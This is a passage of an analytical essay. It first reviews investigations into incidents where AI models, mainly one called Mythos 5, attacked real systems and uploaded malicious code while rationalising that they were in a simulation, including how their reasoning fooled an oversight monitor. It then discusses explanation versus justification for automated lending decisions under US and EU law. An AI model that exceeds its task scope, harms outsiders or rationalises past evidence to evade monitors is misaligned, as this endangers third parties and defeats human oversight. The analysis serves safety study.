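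Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model). On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added to this explanation two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but left open whether the models knew they were online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, gave the revised explanation in full and reported a fourth incident that the first search had missed.

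| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Why the models attacked | They believed that the targets were part of the exercise | They interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task |
| What went wrong | Mainly the test setup | The test setup and the models' behaviour |
| Main evidence | What the models wrote and did | The same, plus questions, edited reruns and internal states |

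The models could not have reached outside systems without the open connection, but the connection doesn't explain why they attacked what they found. A more cautious model could have noticed that it was online and stopped. Both the connection and the models' behaviour were necessary causes of the incidents, so a fault in one doesn't rule out a fault in the other.

The two explanations are also partly compatible. A model can hold a false belief sincerely and still have reached it by bad reasoning.

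### What the models wrote

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Early in the run, the model wrote that PyPI's bot defences looked like the real internet. It then wrote that uploading the package to the real site would be unacceptable, but concluded that the site was simulated. One of its arguments was that the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

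This transcript shows that the model considered the question and answered it badly. Because written reasoning may leave out the real influence, the transcript can't show that this answer led the model to continue.

The transcripts show that no single explanation fits every model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It had accidentally cut off its target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it.

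### The same evidence out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs that it was online by showing fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real after only 1 percent of its actions. It described the evidence as simulated after 72 percent, and after the rest it did not address whether the evidence was real or simulated.

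The model was therefore able to interpret the evidence correctly, but something in its context changed its interpretation. This alone doesn't show that the model was biased, because the prompt said there was no internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and the model then saw a security certificate that was five times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds would still be 99 to 5 in favour of a simulation.

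But three independent signs of that strength would bring the odds to 125 to 99 in favour of the real internet. An honest reasoner could dismiss any one sign but should have changed its mind as they accumulated, unless it had grounds to expect a replica good enough to produce them all. Mythos 5 never tested this systematically.

### Questions during the run

Anthropic also paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on the PyPI plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of answers. That rate fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The rate later jumped to about 40 percent when the harness replaced the long transcript with a summary, a step called compaction.

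These results support claims about what the model would say and show that its answers depended on more than the evidence. The model acknowledged possible harm 13 percent of the time, but this rose to 27 percent when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When the model conceded some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the concession in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent.

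Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. Another possibility is that the model had no settled belief and based each answer on the wording of the question and the text before it. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### Editing the transcript

The edited reruns give stronger evidence because they test what the behaviour depends on. Anthropic changed one part of the Mythos 5 transcript, let the model continue from there and recorded what it did.

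| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the systems were real, just before the model committed to its plan | The model said they might be real 88 percent of the time, up from about 11 percent, but still pursued the plan in about 45 percent of reruns |
| Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | No uploads by the original route, though in 22 percent of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to upload |
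| Added a reminder to stay within the task's scope, immediately before the next action | The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | The model stopped in 40 percent of reruns |

When the model was led to doubt that the systems were simulated, its stated doubts rose sharply, but it attacked almost as often. Only certainty that the systems were real clearly lowered the attack rate. If the model had gone ahead because it thought the systems were probably simulated, doubt should also have lowered the rate. The results fit a model that continues unless it knows the target is real, which is the recklessness that Anthropic describes. The scope reminders also suggest momentum, since a few turns of the model's own activity weakened an instruction it would otherwise have followed.

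The reruns are interventions, so they support claims about how often Mythos 5 attacks from a given point under given conditions. They are weaker evidence about what determined its decision in the original run, because another model supplied the tool results in the longer reruns, and each rerun began with a transcript in which Mythos 5 was already pursuing the task.

For Opus 4.7, the stated reason did pass a causal test. The model had written that the company was real, and with an added registration record confirming this, it engaged the company's systems in 67 percent of reruns, compared with 69 percent without it. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, and a firmer note from the user reduced it to zero. So the model's assumption that it had permission seems to have influenced its decision, even though it always conceded that it had none when Anthropic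 asked who had given permission.

A rerun also undermined one of the hopeful findings from July. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and Anthropic had suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when Anthropic reran the model from that moment for up to ten actions, it backed off only 5.5 percent of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49). If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely.

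### An honest mistake or a convenient one

Someone who makes an honest mistake should read the evidence the same way whichever conclusion suits them, while someone reasoning towards a convenient belief will hold evidence against it to a higher standard. Either may write "this is a simulation" and mean it, so we can't tell which has happened from that sentence alone.

The research model's behaviour looks like the second kind. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It counted 31 percent of its observations as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy, shown the same observations separately, counted 66 percent. In a different rerun, where the instructions let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always gave up within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that pressure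 to finish contributed to the attack, although the rerun measured what the model did, not how it interpreted the evidence.

Another explanation is that the models had learned to assume they were in a simulation whenever they were unsure. Many of their training tasks take place in simulated environments, where this assumption is correct, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may have become a habit. In these incidents, the assumption was also convenient, so a bias towards it fits either explanation.

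An experiment could separate these two explanations by keeping the prompt and the evidence the same but giving the model a task it could complete only if the internet were real. If the model then accepted the certificates as genuine, convenience would probably explain how it read the evidence. If it still concluded that it was in a simulation, habit would be the better explanation. The reruns described above vary the evidence but don't change which conclusion lets the model finish its task.

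A third possibility is that the model knew its targets were real but wrote that they were simulated. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the activations of Mythos 5. Internal signals associated with words such as "perhaps" were slightly more common where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated than in a matched control (11.6 percent of tokens versus 8.2 percent). Natural language autoencoders produced descriptions of the environment as real for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called it simulated. Autoencoders can confabulate, and this figure would be more informative if compared with the rate for a run that really was simulated.

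The autoencoders' output also described some of the model's answers to questions as rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this phrase may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. It calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

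### A monitor that believed the reasoning

The model's written reasoning misled Anthropic's readers in July and would probably have misled a monitor too. When Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a system that reviews its models' activity after the fact, the system flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50 percent.

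However, hiding the reasoning from monitors isn't a general solution. The same system would have caught the research model, but only because that model had described the harm it was doing in its reasoning. The system flagged nothing when it saw only the model's actions and their results. Monitoring both with and without the reasoning would have caught both models. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

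### A second incident with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July, in tests where it deliberately allowed internet access. It found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and in the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. A misconfigured connection can't explain this incident, which makes it less plausible that the earlier ones were mainly a setup problem.

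According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, the institute could not at first say whether the models knew that they were acting in the real world. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) addressed this for the institute by editing the summary from which the model resumed its work. They added up to 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four statements added, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 simulated reruns. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25.

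This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a single plain statement stopped the PyPI upload. Placement may explain the difference, since Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result and the institute put its statements in a summary of earlier work.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, and all of them favoured continuing. The count partly reflects how often a model reached the wrong conclusion, because a model that correctly concludes the maintainer is real doesn't need to argue otherwise.

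The institute and Anthropic therefore agree that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased in favour of its task and that other models have the same problem to a lesser degree, though neither can fully explain the bias. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ more over why newer models behave better. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to training. It had removed from Mythos 5's final training some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, and it now calls this a mistake. On its ten-point scale of biased reasoning, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

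The institute is less sure. In its 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 rarely suspected that its alignment was being tested. The newer models suspected this much more often and may have behaved well for that reason. Anthropic's result for the retrained version is evidence that training helps, but it also came from simulated scenarios, so it doesn't rule out the institute's alternative explanation.

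Anthropic has also agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, and the institute is sharing its own transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review from October, relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it can't independently check either explanation of the incidents.

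## Explaining a decision and justifying it

Even if METR's investigators established exactly why Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public library, nobody would conclude that the upload was acceptable. The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it is easier to miss with loans and jobs, because the cause of a refusal often sounds like a good reason for it. For example, a low income can be both the cause of a loan refusal and a good reason for it.

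The argument for keeping explanation and justification apart has four premises:

1. An explanation of a decision states what brought it about.
2. A justification shows that good and permissible reasons support it.
3. A cause of a decision can be a bad reason for it.
4. A good reason for a decision may have played no part in causing it.

If these are true, someone can explain a decision correctly without justifying it, or justify it without knowing what caused it.

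The first two premises define words that people often use loosely. Babic and colleagues point out that when a parent tells a child to explain why they threw a rock at a window, the parent is asking for a justification, not a description of how the child bent down and picked up the rock.

A medical example supports the third premise. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes a model that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because asthmatic patients went to hospital sooner and received more intensive treatment. A doctor who said that a patient's risk score was low because of asthma would have been right about the model, but asthma would be a bad reason to give that patient less care.

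The lender's two-line rule illustrates the fourth. The rule does not use an applicant's debts, so if the refused applicant already owes more than they can repay, that is a good reason for the refusal but did not cause it.

Now suppose that the lender's program requires both a minimum income and a listed postcode. An applicant fails both checks, but the lender tells them only that their income was too low. This is true, and it is a respectable reason for the outcome. But it doesn't justify the rule, which would also refuse a rich applicant with an unlisted postcode. It also leaves open whether the lender treated this applicant properly, because the postcode check would have excluded them whatever they earned. People who disagree about whether "the decision" was justified may be disagreeing about the outcome, the rule or the treatment.

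### Two lenders with identical refusals

Two hypothetical lenders receive the same 1,000 applications. One approves everyone whose income is above a threshold. The other approves everyone whose postcode is on a list that its managers drew up to exclude Black neighbourhoods. The applicants with incomes above the threshold happen to be exactly those with listed postcodes, so both lenders refuse the same 400 people.

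The two sets of decisions have the same approval rate for each racial group and the same share of loans repaid. Yet the lender with the list seems to have wronged its applicants in a way that the other has not, so whether a refusal is justified seems to depend on more than results.

The lenders would treat some other people differently. A good way for an auditor to detect this is to invent an applicant with a high income and an unlisted postcode, whom the first lender would approve and the second would refuse. But this test may not identify what the second lender did wrong. The people it refused are complaining about how it treated them, not about how it would treat someone the auditor made up.

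In a harder case, a third lender runs the same program as the first, but its managers chose the income threshold because it would exclude most Black applicants. No test of the program could reveal their reason. Any evidence of it would be in emails and meeting minutes.

Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, imagines a mortgage applicant who is told that a lack of long-term loan history made the difference. The lender might use loan history because it indicates responsible use of credit, or only because it correlates with affluence. The applicant gets the same true explanation either way, but Taylor thinks the second basis is arguably less fair.

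Taylor doubts that people can usually learn such reasons, since automated systems have none of their own and companies keep theirs private. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, and argues that unjust outcomes are enough to warrant action, even without proof of unjust intent. This is a sensible way to find wrongs, but it is much less useful for clearing a lender of suspicion, because the lender with the racial list has the same outcomes as the one that looks only at income.

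### What kind of explanation a justification needs

If a true explanation can leave the important question unanswered, one option is to start with the justification and work out what explanation it requires. Gillis and Simons (2019) do this in *Explanation < Justification*. They define accountability as a relation in which one party has to justify its conduct to another and may be sanctioned if the justification is inadequate. The right kind of explanation then depends on who is justifying what to whom.

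One paper describes a hypothetical driver who is paralysed in a crash and asks why it happened. The investigator's report describes the forces on the wheel hub and the molecules of the car's side panels. The report may be accurate, but the driver wants the manufacturer to justify why a wheel came off a car it had serviced a month earlier. Similarly, a lender could give an applicant exact importance scores for income and postcode without justifying its list of favoured postcodes.

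Gillis and Simons also worry that technical explanations can distract people from asking for a justification. If Facebook let users change their recorded gender or location and see how their News Feed changed, many would feel that the company had explained itself, even though it had not justified ranking posts by engagement. Gillis and Simons would have institutions justify such choices mainly to regulators, who have the information and power to challenge them, and less to isolated individuals.

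Selbst and Barocas consider explanations necessary but not sufficient for most aims of law and policy. They distinguish two problems that people tend to confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can follow its rules, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see why they should hold. Even a perfect description of the rules would not solve the second problem.

People usually rely on intuition to judge a model from a description of it. This works for asthma because doctors know how it relates to pneumonia. If the model had relied on a history of skin cancer instead, doctors would not readily see why it mattered, and they might discard a real discovery by dismissing it as an accident of the data. People often use machine learning to find patterns they would not have thought of, so intuition is least helpful when the models are most useful.

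Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they faced. If the lender's records showed that the postcode list had not made its predictions more accurate, the list would be very hard to defend. But the lender writes those records, and a careful process can still produce an unfair rule.

Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that much simpler explanations are often enough to assess a decision. When a council bans tall buildings, people ask what it believed and what it was trying to protect. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli proposes explaining a model in the same way, as if it believed, for instance, that people on low incomes tend to default. The explanation must be brief and must let people predict the model's decisions on other inputs. It doesn't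 justify a decision by itself, because someone who knows the standards of good lending still has to judge whether the belief is a sound basis for refusing a loan.

This standard is stricter than it sounds because it requires prediction. GPT-3.5's stated reasons for choosing a nurse would fail, since they don't predict what happens when the candidates' genders are swapped. But whether an explanation passes depends on which inputs people try. "It believes that people on low incomes default" predicts all 1,000 decisions of both lenders. It fails for the lender with the racial list only when someone invents applicants whose income and postcode don't match.

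Zerilli gives an example with the same difficulty. A tool for assessing criminal offenders used 137 variables, but researchers found that they could predict its scores from as few as two, the offender's age and number of previous convictions. An explanation that cited only those two would be brief and predict well, but it would be wrong for anyone whose score depended on one of the other 135.

Zerilli also assumes that the systems in question, which are trained on labelled examples, are too simple to have deceptive motives. This is plausible for a network that scores loans, but no longer a safe assumption for language models, some of which have referred to hidden goals in their reasoning while behaving well.

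### Explaining afterwards or building something readable

An explanation must be true to help justify a decision, and Babic and Cohen (2024) doubt that explanations from after-the-fact methods such as LIME and SHAP meet even this condition. Restating the objection, Babic and colleagues point out that the simple formula LIME fits to explain why a model refused Steve would be different for Stacey. Steve expects to learn why the model refused him, but he receives a description of a simpler model that gives the same result in his case. He doesn't receive a good normative reason either, because moral considerations play no part in how the software fits the formula.

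Babic compared such explanations to a court clerk's statement that a judge denied a prisoner parole because the prisoner wore an orange shirt, according to *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a 2022 panel.

The objection is right about what people are led to expect, but it goes too far if it means that these methods reveal nothing about causes. An explanation can be true of Steve's case but not Stacey's, since different factors may have decided them. In the *Pando* experiment, attributions helped an auditor predict a model's decisions even when the model gave false explanations of them. People can also check a suspect explanation against what it predicts. If the clerk were right about the shirt, a prisoner in a blue shirt would have a better chance of parole.

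The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain black boxes used for high-stakes decisions and replace them with models simple enough to read, so that there is no gap between the explanation and the model. Babic and colleagues favour this where possible, but say that an equally good simple model can be hard to find, and may not exist for images or text. The proposal is more practical for a loan file with a few dozen entries. Buijsman (2026) notes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that studies have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so a lender shouldn't assume that a readable model would predict worse.

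A model can be readable but unjustified, like the two-line rule. Because the rule is readable, anyone can see the postcode condition and object to it.

### Trusting a model that nobody can explain

Babic and colleagues go further and argue that people can trust a model that nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable and justifiable. Doctors don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of decades of use and the institutions that test and approve drugs. A closer comparison is an appeals court, which reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and normally doesn't ask what actually moved the judge.

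Their main example is Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in a queue for a kidney. Tom is owed moral reasons for his position, such as other patients' greater need or better chance of a successful transplant. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients are Black, young and in good health, and the other 50 are white, older and in poor health. The algorithm puts all the white patients first, and Tom, who is Black, is in position 57. Even someone who doesn't understand the algorithm can see that this ranking would be hard to justify.

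But some of their own qualifications depend on knowing what caused a decision. In a footnote, they accept that it would matter if the trial judge had taken a bribe. A bribed judge can still write an excellent opinion, so the quality of the stated reasons can't be the only thing that matters. They also allow that people may insist that race should never enter into the decision about Tom. That requirement concerns what causes the decision, and the example of the two lenders shows that outcomes alone can't establish whether it is met.

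In another example from Babic and colleagues, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. They say the hospital's rationale may hold if white patients are sicker, but may fail if the hospital is overlooking illness in Black patients, so someone has to find out which is happening.

Their position is therefore more convincing as an argument that a decision can be justified without a complete explanation. To justify Tom's place in the queue, the hospital may need to show that race played no part, which requires much less than a full account of the model's internal steps. Paracetamol is a poor comparison because a patient only needs it to be safe and to work, while Tom also has a claim to be treated fairly.

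A justification may also have to satisfy the person it is addressed to. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that decisions must be justified in the eyes of their recipients. They define justifications as reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable, and base their framework for them on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman.

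In one example, a model's risk score for a loan applicant starts at 0.4. A low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3, and a stable job subtracts 0.1. The total is 0.8, which is above the cut-off, so the lender refuses the loan. The applicant could follow every step and still ask why defaults count for so much or why the cut-off isn't higher, and neither answer can be found in the scores.

Writing for the recipient makes it harder for a lender to hide behind such numbers. But the recipient's acceptance can't be the only test, because people can be persuaded by bad reasons and reject good ones they dislike, just as an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Babic and colleagues warn that organisations could use justifications to placate people, and point out that slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it.

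### Whether people are owed the real reasons

People are owed decisions actually made for permissible reasons, and a decision can have an excellent justification without meeting that standard. The lender with the racial list could truthfully tell a refused applicant that a low income is a good reason to refuse a loan. The applicant could reply that this wasn't why the lender refused. Finding out whether the applicant is right requires knowing what caused the decision.

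*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) uses a case from Washington, D.C. to show why explaining decisions matters. In 2009, the city introduced a model to evaluate its teachers and used the results in deciding whom to fire. Nobody could tell the teachers how the model had produced their evaluations. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

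Vredenburgh argues that people in this position lose "informed self-advocacy", the ability to stand up for themselves. This includes telling decision-makers about their interests, planning around the rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. It matters most in institutions where some people have power over others who can't realistically opt out. Decision-makers there may act on the wrong reasons, and those affected need explanations to challenge them.

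Vredenburgh argues that an interest supports a right only if the interest is important and under threat, the right protects it better than the alternatives would, and the burden is tolerable. The proposed right covers both the causes of decisions and the normative reasons behind them. Experts would provide the explanations for free, and the explanations would concern rules and patterns across the population, so institutions wouldn't have to give everyone a description of the model's inner workings.

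Others reject this conclusion. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. Elanor Taylor thinks that a right rich enough to reveal institutions' reasons would demand far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to bank managers. This burden is a serious objection to a right to know everything about a decision, but a weaker one to a narrower demand, since a lender can find out and disclose whether postcodes affect its decisions without publishing its whole model.

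People act on evidence of a human decision-maker's real reasons when they have it, as with the bribed judge. That is a reason to seek such evidence about models too, even though it may seem unfair when people often don't know their own real reasons. The evidence can be easier to get for a model than for a person, because an auditor can rerun the model.

Buijsman also argues that an opaque model's accuracy does not guarantee good results, though defenders of such models often say accuracy is enough. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision, and people use accurate advice badly. In one experiment, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent with help from an AI that was right 86 percent of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with it. In another, 181 recruiters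 did worse with a more accurate AI than with a less accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. Buijsman expects good explanations to help but concedes that the evidence is limited.

The argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. An applicant may accept every fact in the file and still object to how the lender reasoned from them. Buijsman argues that to make that objection, the applicant has to know what led to the decision, which figures for the model's accuracy don't show.

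Buijsman concludes that the final decision has to be explainable, which an organisation can achieve even if the model is opaque. One example is a health insurer whose model pays straightforward claims automatically and passes the rest to employees, who decide without its help. Only employees reject claims, so someone can give reasons for every rejection.

A lender could copy this arrangement, but it would still need to test the model. Suppose the model automatically approves most people from listed postcodes and sends everyone else to a loan officer. The officer might honestly refuse someone because of a low income, even though the model has already approved a person with the same income from a listed postcode. The officer's reasons would explain the refusal, but not why the model sent only one of these two people to the officer.

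### Facts to test and values to choose

The facts a lender needs about a model depend on whether the lender is trying to justify an outcome, a rule or its treatment of a particular person.

| What the lender has to justify | Facts that tests and records can supply | Questions of value that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing this applicant | How accurate the model is for people with similar files | How much risk is too much |
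| Using this rule | Which changes to a file alter the decision, and how often the model is wrong about each group | Which inputs are permissible, and which errors are worse |
| How it treated this applicant | Which version of the model decided, and whether the postcode affected the result | Whether a bad reason matters when a good one was enough by itself |

The lender can establish these facts without a complete account of the model's internal steps, although it may need to look inside the model to find out whether the postcode affected a particular refusal. It also needs facts that are not about the model, such as whether income predicts repayment and why its managers drew up the list.

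The question of how much risk is too much shows why better testing can't replace a choice of values. Suppose that the lender earns 1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses 4,000 on one that isn't. If p is the chance of default, it breaks even when

> (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 4,000, so p = 0.2.

An applicant with a 25 percent chance of default is therefore a bad risk. But someone who thinks that the benefit to borrowers should count too might add 1,000 for every loan that is repaid. The break-even point then becomes

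> (1 − p) × 2,000 = p × 4,000, so p = 1/3,

and the same applicant should get the loan. Tests can show that 25 percent is an accurate estimate, but they can't show whose benefit the lender ought to count. Babic and colleagues make the general point that the facts people can collect don't determine which ethical principle to adopt, and for this reason they are sceptical of automating justifications.

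Even the lender that looks only at income faces a question of fairness. Some of its applicants may earn little because employers discriminated against them, and their low incomes may still predict default accurately. Understanding the model completely would not settle whether the lender may fairly hold those incomes against them.

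## What the law accepts as reasons

Several laws already require that refused applicants be given an explanation, though people disagree about whether one is morally owed. What counts as a reason differs between these laws, so an explanation that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also gives refused applicants the right to learn why they were refused. Regulation B, which implements the act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

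The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if applicants would not see its connection with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is the age of the applicant's car. The lender doesn't have to give a set number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help. It also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

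This is a duty to report explanatory reasons, so a lender can meet it by accurately naming the reasons it used, even if they were bad ones. If the lender in our example cited the applicant's debts, which its two-line rule ignores, the notice would be unlawful even if the applicant owed far too much.

### Two circulars and their withdrawal

Two CFPB circulars applied these rules to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use models too opaque for the lender to identify the reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand one's own methods is no defence. According to a footnote, after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

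The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses the checklist of common reasons on the agency's sample forms. For example, a lender whose model rejects an applicant because of their profession has probably broken the law if it ticks "insufficient projected income", even if it believes the profession matters because of future earnings.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it wanted to issue only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but it does not appear to have reissued either circular.

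The circulars only interpreted the act and the regulation, so withdrawing them changed neither. An unofficial copy of the rules on the website CustomsMobile, last checked in August 2026, still includes the instruction that a lender can't satisfy the law by ticking the closest reason on the form. Lenders therefore have the same duty as before, but the CFPB is less likely to enforce it.

### A notice for the refused applicant

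The applicant in the lending example has a low income and an unlisted postcode. The lender could write:

> We are unable to offer you the loan you applied for. Our principal reasons are:
>
> 1. Your income
> 2. Your postcode, which is not on our list of favoured postcodes
>
> [A standard paragraph stating that federal law forbids discrimination in lending and naming the agency that enforces it]

If the program checks both conditions, both reasons belong in the notice. The CFPB's interpretation requires a lender to name any factor that triggers an automatic refusal, such as a past bankruptcy. Either condition in the two-line rule triggers one. The lender could shorten the second reason to "your postcode", but "your circumstances" would be too vague.

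If the program instead stops once it finds the income too low, the lender hasn't "actually considered" the postcode, and the notice should probably list only income. So the two programs seem to require different notices, even though no test on inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

### Whether a Shapley ranking would do

Regulation B lets lenders choose how to select reasons from a scoring system, and the CFPB describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, either for applicants who just passed or for all applicants. Any other method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable.

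Here is an invented scoring system with a pass mark of 100:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Debts | 25 | 45 | 40 |
| Time at address | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 100 | 110 |

The applicant falls furthest short on debts when compared with those who just passed (20 points, against 15 for income), but on income when compared with all applicants (25 points, against 15 for debts). A lender that gave only one reason could therefore cite either debts or income, depending on which comparison it chose.

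When a system adds up points like this, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points minus the baseline group's average. A Shapley ranking would then give the same order as the CFPB's method if the lender used one of the two approved groups as its baseline. Restricting the baseline to these groups limits a lender's freedom to hide a factor by choosing a convenient one.

The two-line rule doesn't add up points, so the match is no longer guaranteed. Income and postcode get equal negative scores against either approved group, as long as the group includes someone the lender approved. These scores give the right notice for the program that checks both conditions. But the scores are the same for the program that stops after checking income, so its notice would list a postcode it never read. For a more complex model, the lender would also need evidence that the scores reflect what the model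 does. A language model's own list of reasons would need the same kind of check.

### Whether the notice helps

The notice is supposed to discourage discrimination, help applicants improve their credit and let them correct mistakes. It works best for correcting mistakes. Someone whose file contains the wrong postcode would see "your postcode" in the notice and know what to dispute.

The notice is much less helpful to an applicant whose file is accurate. The lender doesn't have to disclose its income threshold or list of postcodes, or say whether one change would be enough. If the notice lists only income, the applicant might spend two years getting a better-paid job, apply again and receive a second accurate notice that lists only the postcode.

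The rules are more demanding when a person and a model share the decision. If a model neither approves nor rejects an application and a loan officer then refuses it, the CFPB requires the notice to give reasons from both stages. For example, if the model approves most applicants from listed postcodes and leaves all other applicants to an officer, the notice may have to cite the postcode as well as the officer's reason.

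### An accurate reason can be unlawful

Naming the postcode in a notice doesn't make it a lawful reason. If the managers drew up the list to exclude Black applicants, they broke the law even if their notices are accurate.

The law is less clear if the list has that effect unintentionally. For decades, Regulation B included an "effects test", under which a practice with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful unless the lender could justify it. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed this test. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have challenged the change in court, and the parties will file arguments until January 2027.

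The effects test came closer than any other part of these rules to requiring a justification. Without it, a case under the act depends on whether the lender meant to discriminate, and tests of the model may not reveal that.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union established what this means in practice in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

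A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had found the opposite. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment properly, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had already done enough.

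CK went back to court, where an expert recommended that she receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The company would also give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

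The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the company can't use the system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it. The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let people contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't use either to work out what to object to.

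The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. If the lender's income threshold were 40,000, it could write:

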